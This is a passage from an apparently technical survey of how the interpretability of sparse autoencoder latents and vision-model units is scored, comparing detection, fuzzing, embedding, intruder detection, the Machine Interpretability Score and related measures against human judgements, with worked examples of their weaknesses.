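Simulation scoring takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Detection scoring needs only a yes or no for each passage. The scorer gets an explanation and five passages and returns a list such as 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. Paulo and colleagues argue that this captures most of what matters about an SAE latent, since a latent is at zero almost all the time and the main question is whether it fires.

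They tested each explanation on 100 activating passages, ten from each activation decile, and 100 random passages that did not activate the latent. If the scorer marks $h$ of the $P$ activating passages and wrongly marks $f$ of the $N$ others, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{h}{P} + \frac{N-f}{N}\right)$$

The score rises when the explanation describes the right kind of passage. It does not depend on whether the explanation identifies the right token or whether a passage activates the latent strongly or weakly.

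The result depends on the passages that don't activate the feature. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, discusses a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Bills and colleagues had already found a "don't stop" neuron. Leo Gao discovered it and was the first on the team to notice that explanations were too broad.

Suppose a test has 10 passages that activate this feature and 10 that do not. Five of the non-activating passages use "stop" differently, as in "the bus stop" or "stop at the lights". The explanation "the word stop" fits all 10 activating passages but also those five, so its recall is 1.0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.75. A narrower explanation, "stop after don't", might fit only 6 of the activating passages but none of the others.

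| Explanation | Recall | Balanced accuracy when 5 of the 10 other passages contain "stop" | Balanced accuracy when none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop after don't or won't" | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "the word stop" | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| "stop after don't" | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If none of the other passages contain "stop", the broad explanation gets a perfect score, so the test can't distinguish it from the correct one. The narrow explanation still gets 0.80 and ranks below the broad one. The ranking depends on how many hard passages the researcher includes. With four instead of five, the broad and narrow explanations would tie at 0.80.

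Random sampling rarely supplies hard passages. If one token in 10,000 is "stop", there is only about a 27 percent chance that at least one of 100 random 32-token passages contains it. A single false alarm among 100 passages would lower balanced accuracy by just 0.005.

Simulation scoring has the same weakness. EleutherAI points out that a scorer could predict a high activation for "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found such low precision among highly scored explanations. They tested the explanations on matching text, whether or not it activated the neuron.

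#### Choosing harder passages

One way to test an explanation on harder passages is to use ones that activate a neighbour (another latent with almost the same direction) but not the latent itself. Larger SAEs often split a latent into several narrower ones, so the neighbours of the "stop" latent might include one that responds to bus stops. Earlier work cited by Paulo and colleagues found that many explanations could not distinguish between latents with very similar directions.

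But two similar latents often fire on the same passage. EleutherAI tried the method but put the results in an appendix because its version did not fully account for this overlap. Language models could write the harder passages instead, but EleutherAI found that the models weren't very good at writing text that almost fits a concept.

How hard the passages should be also depends on what the explanation is for. "The word stop" may be good enough for a researcher who wants a rough map of a million latents, but it would be a poor explanation for someone who wants to use the latent to find every "stop" in a document, since the latent would miss most of them.

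Balanced accuracy can be high for an overly broad explanation even when the test uses a realistic mixture of text. Suppose a latent fires on 1 passage in 10,000 and its explanation fits that passage and 9 others. Balanced accuracy would be above 0.999, but precision would be 0.10 because the explanation is wrong about 9 of the 10 passages it fits.

#### The SAEBench version

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, includes a version of detection that uses only 14 test passages per latent. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes it, the explainer receives 10 of the passages that activate the latent most strongly and 5 sampled from the rest, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. Highlighting marks the tokens with more than 1 percent of the latent's maximum activation. The scorer then receives 2 new passages of each kind and 10 random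 ones, without highlighting, and lists the ones it predicts will activate the latent.

The score is plain accuracy, the share of the 14 passages that the scorer gets right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{m=1}^{14}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $\hat{y}_m$ is the scorer's answer for passage $m$, $y_m$ is the right answer, and the bracket equals 1 when they match. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a scorer that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. An explanation that catches only two of the four activating passages gets 0.86, and "the word stop" gets 1.0 unless one of the 10 random passages happens to contain "stop". The gap between a useless explanation and a perfect one is only 0.29, and overly broad explanations lose almost no points.

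This makes it harder to interpret SAEBench's finding that average scores generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Latents in larger dictionaries may be easier to explain, but they also tend to be narrower. If a latent for "stop" splits into several latents for "stop" in different contexts, the explanation "the word stop" would still score 1.0 for each of them. The results don't show how much of the rise would remain in a test with harder passages.

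### Fuzzing scoring

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. EleutherAI's first version took seven activating passages from each activation decile and highlighted the activating tokens in five of them and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. The score is again balanced accuracy, with correctly and incorrectly highlighted passages as the two groups.

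EleutherAI found that its scorer mostly failed to reject the incorrectly highlighted passages, and suspected that the task was too hard for the model. A low fuzzing score can therefore result from a weak scorer as well as a bad explanation.

An explanation can score well on fuzzing by naming the right kind of token, even if it describes little of the context. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent explained as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could see that a highlighted "is" fitted it. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because nearly every English passage has such a verb and the explanation didn't indicate which passages activate the latent.

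The "stop" feature would cause a similar problem. In a passage containing "don't stop", the incorrect highlighting would usually fall on another word, so the explanation "the word stop" would usually be enough to answer correctly.

Fuzzing is also easier than simulation when the active tokens are a small part of a larger unit of text. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily tell whether the highlighting was on a web address, but simulation required it to predict which parts of the address activated the latent.

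### Embedding and surprisal scoring

Two other methods from Paulo and colleagues don't ask the scorer for a yes or no. Embedding scoring uses a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The explanation, with a short instruction to find related sentences, serves as a search query $q$. The similarity between the query and a passage $x$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

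$$\mathrm{sim}(x) = \frac{e(q)\cdot e(x)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(x)\rVert}$$

The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen non-activating one. If $A$ is the set of activating passages and $N$ is the set of others,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|N|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{n\in N}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{sim}(a) > \mathrm{sim}(n)]$$

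For embedding scores, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The score is high when activating passages share a subject with the explanation, but it is often misleading when the pattern is grammatical. One latent fires on the word "plus", and its explanation mentions conjunctions and additional information. It scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about the cost of a unit "plus installation" is hardly about conjunctions.

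Another explanation, about words that indicate movement or progression, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages mentioned movement, but the scorer picked the wrong words within them.

Surprisal scoring tests whether the explanation makes a passage easier for a language model to predict. If $z$ is the explanation and $\tilde{z}$ is the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences", the value of the explanation for passage $x$ is

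$$I(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

The score is the AUROC with $I(x)$ in place of the similarity. A good explanation should help the scorer predict the text of activating passages more than that of other passages, but it can fail to do so if the scorer makes little use of it.

Paulo and colleagues compared the methods on 800 explanations. They also estimated what each would cost with 100 passages per latent, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding scoring.

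| Method | Cost for 100,000 latents | Spearman correlation with simulation | Spearman correlation with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all tokens in one prompt | $3,600 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Detection | $588 | 1 with itself, 0.44 with simulation | 1 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Simulation and fuzzing test whether an explanation identifies the right tokens, while detection, embedding and surprisal test whether it identifies the right passages. An explanation can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

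### Rating the fit on a rubric

A scorer can also read a passage that activates a feature and rate how well the explanation fits it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this method on SAEs with up to 34 million latents, which they trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, this rubric:

| Score | How the explanation relates to the passage |
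|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to what is near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Claude rated how well about 1,000 activations fitted the explanation for each of four latents with straightforward meanings, and the researchers plotted the ratings against activation strength. Strong activations fitted the explanations very well, but weak ones often didn't. For example, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The plots show where an explanation stops working, which a single average would not. The researchers also used the rubric on random samples and found that latents scored significantly higher than neurons.

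A high rating means that the concept is present when the latent fires. Because the rubric covers only activating passages, it can't show whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present. For example, "the word stop" could get a 3 on every passage that activates the "stop" latent, even if the latent doesn't fire on other uses of the word. Showing crowd workers only the images that activate a neuron most strongly creates the same problem. The rubric does, however, penalise explanations that are only loosely related to the text.

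Templeton and colleagues call the missing property sensitivity and say they found it hard to measure because they had no easy way to generate unbiased text about a concept. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language.

Researchers still use rubrics of this kind. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and returns an explanation, the type of trigger and a score. An SAE's score is the average over 100 latents, chosen at random from those that pass filters on activation and number of passages. This is quicker than a separate test, but the model scores each explanation on the same passages it used to write the explanation. These passages also have the strongest activations, where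 the ratings of Templeton and colleagues were highest.

### Purity

Purity measures how well a feature's activations predict whether the concept is present, whereas most of the methods so far test how well the explanation predicts activations. To measure purity, *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes natural passages with high and low activations and has a language model rate how clearly each one expresses the concept in the explanation. It discards the ambiguous passages and ranks the rest by activation.

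They then move a threshold down the ranking. At each threshold $j$, precision $p_j$ is the share of passages above it that express the concept, and recall $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages that are above it. Purity is the average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

If three of six passages express the concept and they rank first, second and fourth by activation, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. If they rank second, third and fourth, purity falls to 0.64, because the passage with the strongest activation does not express the concept. Purity is therefore good at detecting a polysemantic feature whose explanation covers only one of its meanings.

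Purity is worse at detecting an explanation that is too broad. In the example with 20 passages, "the word stop" fits the 10 activating passages and 5 of the others. The 10 non-activating passages are all tied at zero activation. The explanation's purity would be 0.92, even though a third of the passages it fits don't activate the feature.

Puri and colleagues also use the rated passages to calculate responsiveness, which is $|2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1|$ with activations in place of similarities. Because of the absolute value, neurons that signal a concept with unusually low activations can also score high. With ties counted as half, "the word stop" would get a responsiveness of 0.67, so using both measures gives a better picture than purity alone. Both measures would be 1.0 if none of the non-activating passages contained "stop".

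They compared these measures with simulation scores for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The explanations came from a model that another team had trained to get high simulation scores. The 10 percent of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on responsiveness and worse on purity.

### Writing new text from an explanation

A scorer can also write its own test passages. EleutherAI had a language model write 10 passages to fit an explanation, and the score was the number that activated the latent. This method can expose an explanation that is too broad. If a latent responds to "don't stop" and "won't stop" but the explanation is only "the word stop", the model may write about bus stops. In a test of 300 explanations, a significant fraction did not lead to passages that activated the latent, though some of these failures could be due to the model that wrote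 the passages. The method can also miss part of what a latent responds to, since the passages might all contain "don't stop" and never "won't stop".

Puri and colleagues call their version clarity. They compare activations on the new passages with activations on random natural text, using the same formula as for responsiveness. One latent responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", as in "with two wins under her belt", but its explanation was just "belt". Clarity was low because the explanation didn't lead the model to write the phrase. Purity and responsiveness were high, presumably because few of the natural passages used to compute them were about ordinary belts.

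*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a simpler test alongside one of the latent's effect on the model's output. A language model writes five passages that should activate the latent and five neutral ones, and the explanation passes if the average activation is higher for the first group:

$$\bar{m}_{\text{activating}} > \bar{m}_{\text{neutral}}$$

An explanation can pass with only a small difference. If all five neutral passages had zero activation, the explanation "the word stop" would pass as long as one of the other five happened to contain "don't stop".

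## The same test taken by people and by machines

If a person gives a feature a low rating and a language model gives the feature's explanation a high score, the cause could be the difference in judges or the difference in tasks. Giving both judges the same test rules out the second cause. Several tests work for both people and machines and need no written explanation. The judge, which can be a person, a language model or a formula that measures image similarity, studies examples of what activates a feature and then answers a question that has a right answer.

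### Word intrusion

The idea comes from topic models, which find themes in a large collection of documents without anyone specifying them beforehand. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities. In a collection of newspaper articles, one topic might give high probabilities to "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting", while another might make no sense to a reader. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) measured this difference with a task they called word intrusion.

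The judge sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, so judges can't spot it just because it is a rare word. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people quickly pick "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right. A topic's score is the share of judges who find the intruder.

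Chang and colleagues had eight crowd workers judge each topic. They compared three kinds of topic model, with 50 to 150 topics each, on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. Until then, researchers had mostly judged topic models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents. The kind that usually predicted best got the worst scores from people. This may be partly because that kind of model allows topics to be related, so its intruder words may have come from topics close to the one being tested, which makes the questions harder.

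Scores can also fall below the level of guessing. One topic included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder. They had recognized a theme that did not cover every word the model had put in the topic. Random guessing would have spread their answers over all six words shown.

### What happened to the automated substitute

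Crowd workers are too slow and expensive for developers who want to compare many versions of a model, so researchers looked for a formula that could stand in for them. The one they settled on, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), gives a high score to a topic whose words often appear near one another in a large reference collection. For each pair of words,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

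Here $P(w_i)$ is the share of short stretches of text, usually ten words long, that contain the word $w_i$, and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. If two words each appear in 1 percent of stretches and appear together in 0.5 percent, their NPMI is 0.74. If they appear together only as often as expected by chance, their NPMI is 0. The topic's score is the sum of the NPMI values for all pairs of its top words.

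A 2014 study found that some of these formulas correlated with people's ratings and intrusion scores, especially when averaged over all of a model's topics. The study tested only older kinds of topic model. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers then stopped asking people to judge topics. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on topic models built with neural networks. All of them claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and none included a systematic human evaluation.

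They therefore compared one older model with two neural ones on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with at least 15 crowd workers per topic. They calculated that the eight workers in earlier studies were too few to detect realistic differences between models. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI. It also scored highest on the intrusion test taken by people, but by a smaller margin, and people rated the older model highest.

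The automated scores for individual topics correlated with people's judgements at between 0.17 and 0.48, depending on the formula, the task and the reference collection. Even with the best formulas, when one set of topics scored significantly higher than another, people saw no meaningful difference about a fifth of the time.

One reason is that the formulas favour obscure topics. The words "inc", "6mo", "earns", "otc" and "qtr" often appear together in the newspaper's financial tables, so their topic had a very high NPMI, but people gave it a low rating. Workers said they knew the words more than 90 percent of the time for two of the models, but only 70 percent for the model with the highest NPMI. That model's human scores rose when Hoyle and colleagues left out answers from people who didn't know the words.

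People's answers weren't always a good guide either. Only 23 percent of workers found the intruder in a topic that included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker". These words come from the newspaper's property listings, so the topic reflects a real pattern that most of them missed, though someone who knew the newspaper well might have seen it.

Word intrusion also tests each topic separately, so it can't show whether two topics are nearly the same. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) adds a task in which people judge whether a set of words mixes different topics. Tests of single SAE latents have the same limitation, since two latents that fire on the same passages could both get perfect scores.

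### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose replaced the words with passages of 32 tokens, because many latents activate on several tokens in a passage. The judge sees five numbered passages and has to pick the one that doesn't activate the latent. That passage does activate other latents in the SAE.

In the other four passages, markers highlight the tokens that activate the latent. In the intruder, they highlight about as many tokens, chosen at random, so the judge can't identify it by its lack of highlighting.

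The random highlighting gives a different clue, though. For the latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the highlighted word would be "stop" in four passages and perhaps "table" in the fifth. Someone who thinks the latent responds to every "stop" would do as well as someone who knows the full rule. As with fuzzing, a correct answer may require only a rough idea of which tokens matter.

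In each trial, all four activating passages come from one randomly chosen activation decile, so they activate the latent about equally strongly. Repeating the test over all ten deciles shows whether the latent makes sense only when it activates most strongly. A latent's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles.

#### How people did

Paulo and Belrose did the human trials themselves, on 105 latents from four SAEs. They had trained the SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They averaged 64 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Allowing for lucky guesses, they knew the answer about 55 percent of the time.

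Latents varied widely around the average. A third scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Accuracy averaged 78 percent in the highest activation decile and was lower for weaker activations, though still well above guessing. The most interpretable latents stayed above 75 percent even in the lowest deciles.

These scores are imprecise for single latents because people did 10 to 20 trials on each. Over 15 trials, a latent with a true accuracy of 64 percent would typically score about 12 percentage points too high or too low.

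#### How the language models did

Five language models then took the same test on the same latents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the latents in much the same order as people's scores did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83. The table gives Pearson correlations for all five models.

| Judge | Correlation with people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.80 |
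| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 |

The smallest model found the intruder only 27 percent of the time, so most of its low scores reflect its own weakness at the task. The test requires a fairly capable model, which makes it expensive to run on millions of latents.

The four stronger models mostly agreed with one another slightly more than with people, with correlations of about 0.85 to 0.90. The simpler explanation is random error, which lowers correlations. Each model did 100 trials per latent in this comparison, so its scores contain much less random error than people's. The models may also share a way of reading the passages that people don't.

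People mostly scored higher than the models. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news because it suggests that the models aren't finding complicated patterns that people can't see. People may also have scored higher because they could remember earlier trials on the same latent, while the models started every trial from scratch. The researchers mixed up the order of the latents to reduce this advantage, but someone who has seen a latent a dozen times may still recognize it. A model could also have understood a few latents better than people did, even though people scored higher on average.

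A bigger limitation is that the two human judges were researchers who had designed the test and had long experience with SAE latents. On 40 latents that both judged, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one researcher's and 0.69 with the other's, so how well a model matches people could depend a good deal on who the people are. Crowd workers might do worse than researchers on this test, as they did when Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two groups at labelling images.

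The paper is also inconsistent about its sample sizes. The text gives 105 latents, but the caption for the comparison of judges gives 56 and a caption in the appendix gives 112. According to the text, Claude did 50 trials per latent, but the captions give 100 for the models. These discrepancies probably do not affect the main results much. An earlier version with 56 latents reported a human accuracy of 65 percent and a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with Claude.

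#### Latents with two meanings

A latent can also score well on this test even if it stands for more than one thing. Suppose a latent fires equally often on Korean text and on HTTP requests, and the intruder is about gardening. If the four activating passages are two of each kind or all of one kind, the gardening passage clearly stands out. If three are of one kind and one is of the other, two passages look out of place, and the judge has to guess between them.

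The first two cases together happen half the time, and the third happens the other half. The judge's expected accuracy is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

This is higher than the average for latents in the study. For a latent with three equally common meanings, the same reasoning gives 56 percent. Only a latent with many unrelated meanings would fall to the level of guessing. Explanation scores have a similar weakness. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a feature with five unrelated meanings can score as high as a feature with one, provided the explanation lists all five.

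A high score for the Korean and HTTP latent is correct under Paulo and Belrose's definition of "interpretable". The score is misleading only if it is taken as evidence that the latent has a single meaning.

#### Intruders from the same latent

The test can also show whether a latent's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. In this version, all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different activation decile. If the latent only marked whether a concept was present, strongly and weakly activating passages would look alike and the judge would have to guess. If it measured the degree of something, such as anger, passages from distant deciles would be easier to tell apart than those from neighbouring ones.

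Llama 3.1 70B took this test on 3,700 latents. Its accuracy was highest, at 51 percent, when four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder came from the lowest. When the four came from a low decile, it never did meaningfully better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. When the intruder was a strongly activating passage among weakly activating ones, its accuracy was about 13 percent, clearly below chance.

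Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not simple switches for a single concept. They also found no clear evidence of latents that measure a degree of something, which should have produced about the same results in both directions. One possible reason for the 13 percent is that the strongest passage is often the clearest example of the pattern. A judge who can barely see what the weak passages have in common might keep the clear example and reject one of the vague ones.

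### Example embedding scoring

Paulo and Belrose also tried a judge that takes less compute, a small embedding model. Their method, example embedding scoring, checks whether passages that activate a latent have similar embeddings. It resembles embedding scoring but uses activating passages in place of the explanation.

Each trial uses a set of activating passages $E^+$, a set of other passages $E^-$, and two new passages to classify. One of the new passages, $q^+$, activates the latent, and the other, $q^-$, doesn't. If $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity between a new passage and a set, then

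$$\Delta_+ = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(q^+, E^+) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(q^+, E^-)$$

$$\Delta_- = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(q^-, E^-) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(q^-, E^+)$$

Both numbers are positive if each new passage is closer to its own set than to the other. For example, if $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the activating passages and 0.4 to the others, $\Delta_+$ is 0.2. The researchers combine the results of many trials into an AUROC.

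Scores from an off-the-shelf embedding model correlated at only 0.42 with people's intruder accuracy. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the model didn't interpret the markers around the active tokens correctly and so compared the passages as a whole. They fine-tuned it on about 300 latents from a different language model, training it to produce similar embeddings for passages that activate the same latent. This raised the correlation to 0.78.

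| Method | Uses a written explanation | Correlation with people's intruder accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding, fine-tuned | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |
| Example embedding, off the shelf | No | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.77 on 105 latents has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so the order of the first three methods could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and detection is too large for chance to explain.

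Fuzzing needs an explanation, but its scores matched people's about as well as those of a language model that took the same test as they did. This weakens the case for dropping explanations to get closer to human judgement, though it doesn't affect the argument that writing them adds arbitrary choices. Whether the judge sees highlighted tokens may matter more than whether it gets an explanation. It sees them in the three methods that did well, as people did in their test, but in detection it sees only the passage and the explanation.

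The fine-tuning may have made the embedding model resemble fuzzing in particular. Paulo and Belrose trained it only on latents that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, which would have excluded any latent whose pattern people can see but the explanation pipeline misses. Its scores correlated more strongly with fuzzing (0.87) than with people's scores (0.78).

In latents from two other models, a language model's intruder accuracy also correlated more strongly with fuzzing than with detection. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.67 on Gemma 2 9B, and 0.70 and 0.55 on Pythia-160M. No people took the test on these latents.

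### The Machine Interpretability Score

A program can also take the forced-choice test for vision models in place of a person. It chooses the new image that looks more like the strongly activating reference images, so it needs a good measure of how similar two images look to people.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had a program take the test using LPIPS, which compares how an image-classifying network responds to two images. They checked the program's choices against people's answers in the 2023 forced-choice study. The program predicted people's choices moderately well for the early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, but did worse on the later layers, which tend to respond to more abstract things than colours and textures.

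A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a newer measure called DreamSim, which its developers had fine-tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike. If $f(q,e)$ is the DreamSim similarity of two images, the first step is to average it over the nine reference images in a set $E$:

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e)$$

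The second step is to calculate how much more a new image $q$ resembles the strongly activating set $E^+$ than the weakly activating set $E^-$:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

If the strongly activating new image $q^+$ has the larger value, the program would choose correctly. A sigmoid function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

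$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks. If the two new images are equally similar to the strongly activating set and to the weakly activating set, $p$ is 0.5, the chance level. The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly $p$ rises as the difference grows. Zimmermann and colleagues chose it using human scores for a random 5 percent of the units that people had judged. It is the only fitted parameter, so the method has little capacity to overfit the human data.

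#### Checking it against people

The researchers first compared MIS with the 2023 human scores, which came from about 30 people per unit, and found a correlation of 0.80 across the 767 units. With so few answers per unit, the human scores contain random error, so no measure could match them perfectly. The researchers estimated that the highest correlation they could expect was about 0.82, by simulating each person's answer as a weighted coin toss with the unit's human score as the probability of a correct answer.

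Averaging the scores over all the units in each model raised the correlation with people to 0.98, but averages are much easier to match. LPIPS and a third similarity measure, DISTS, did about as well as DreamSim at this level, but their correlations for individual units were only 0.50 and 0.70. A measure that ranks whole models correctly can therefore be a poor guide to any one unit. Topic-model researchers had the same problem when they relied on coherence formulas that worked best for averages.

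For the second check, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a new experiment. They calculated the MIS of units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had never judged, and chose the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each model. They had 236 people take the forced-choice test on these units. People did best on the units with high MIS, worst on the units with low MIS, and in between on the randomly chosen units from the earlier study. The correlation between MIS and people's scores was 0.85.

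This is stronger evidence than a match with old data, because MIS was computed before people gave their answers. But choosing only units with extreme scores makes a high correlation easier to get, since it leaves out the many units in the middle, which are harder to rank. Both checks also used the images that activate each unit most and least strongly. In the 2023 study, people's scores fell sharply on less extreme images, and neither check tested whether MIS would still match them there.

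#### What it made possible

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, using about 1,000 GPU hours. They estimate that collecting human answers on this scale would have cost more than a billion dollars. The models' average MIS ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Models that classified images better tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The 2023 study, which covered only nine models, had found only that better classifiers weren't more interpretable.

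Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked a ResNet-50 through its training. Its MIS rose to about 0.93 in the first round, then declined as the model became more accurate. They suggest that the model first learns simple things such as colours, which are easy to recognize, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Even before training, the score was above the level of guessing, apparently because the untrained units depended heavily on colour, so a unit can score well above 0.5 without having learned anything.

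The original human data covered nine trained models. No one has compared MIS with people on the other 826 models or in the early stages of training. The decline during training could therefore also mean that DreamSim is worse than people at recognizing complex features.

MIS was also used to test whether gated SAEs are more interpretable than standard ones, which human ratings had not settled. On one layer of GoogLeNet, MIS showed no systematic difference between them. The SAEs did about as well as the layer's neurons, which already scored 0.91. On a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50, SAEs raised the average from 0.85 to as much as 0.92. No people judged these latents, so these results depend on MIS being as accurate for SAE latents as for ordinary units.

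*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a blinded study in which four people, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite used the same rubric to rate sets of four images that three visualization methods generated for 100 SAE features. The people and both AI models gave the same method the highest ratings. They may still have disagreed about many individual features, just as LPIPS and DISTS matched people on whole models but not on units.

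### The MonoSemanticity score

Another way to test a feature is to measure how similar the images that activate it are to one another. Klindt and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of the five images that activated each feature most strongly. Pach and colleagues introduced the MonoSemanticity score for SAEs trained on vision models. According to Klotz and colleagues, this score also gives more weight to images that activate the latent more strongly.

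Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on two photographs of cats and 2 on a photograph of a car. The similarity between the cats is 0.9, and the similarity between the car and each cat is 0.1. The plain average over the three pairs is 0.37. If each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two activations, the cat pair gets a weight of 100 and the other two pairs get 20 each. The average is then

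$$\frac{100\times 0.9 + 20\times 0.1 + 20\times 0.1}{140} = 0.67$$

If the car activated the latent as strongly as the cats did, the weighted average would fall to 0.37. The score therefore penalizes a latent with two unrelated meanings, even though such a latent could do well on intruder detection. The score also depends on the similarity measure. A latent that fires on anything striped might activate on zebras, deckchairs and bar codes. People would find this easy to understand, but the latent might score low if the similarity measure mainly reflects what kind of object an image shows.

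Klotz and colleagues tested whether several measures could tell trained SAEs from an untrained SAE and from random activations. A useful measure should give trained SAEs clearly higher scores. The MonoSemanticity score, averaged over all latents, differed little among the three on both image collections. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that its designers didn't intend it to score a whole SAE.

One possible reason is that the SAE's input already groups similar images together. In a good vision model, even a random direction can have several similar images among those furthest along it. The untrained latents would then get reasonable scores because of the vision model alone. For a single latent, the score may still be a fair measure of how much its images have in common.

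### Comparing latents with people's labels

Klotz and colleagues' own method uses human judgement without asking anyone to look at a latent. They take two collections of images that people have already labelled and check whether the latents fire on the images with a given label. One collection contains photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as belly pattern. The other, COCO, contains everyday scenes labelled for objects such as cars and umbrellas.

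For each label, they treat a latent as on or off and measure the match with an $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 photographs have a label, and a latent fires on 50 of them and nothing else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its $F_1$ is 0.67. But SAEs often split a concept among several latents, so a second latent might fire on 40 of the remaining 50, along with 10 photographs without the label. If a photograph counts as a match when either latent fires, the two together have a precision, recall and $F_1$ of 0.9.

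Their procedure builds such groups one latent at a time. It finds the latent that best fits the label, sets aside the images that latent covers, and then looks for the latent that best fits the remaining images. It stops after three latents, or sooner if adding another doesn't improve the result. These groups consistently matched the labels better than single latents did.

Grouping latents doesn't solve every kind of splitting. To motivate the method, Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" being split into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Because the procedure counts an image if either latent fires, this pair would also cover striped wings and plain bellies. The procedure works better when each latent covers some of the birds with striped bellies.

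Larger dictionaries have more latents that could match a label by chance. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

#### Changing one thing in an image

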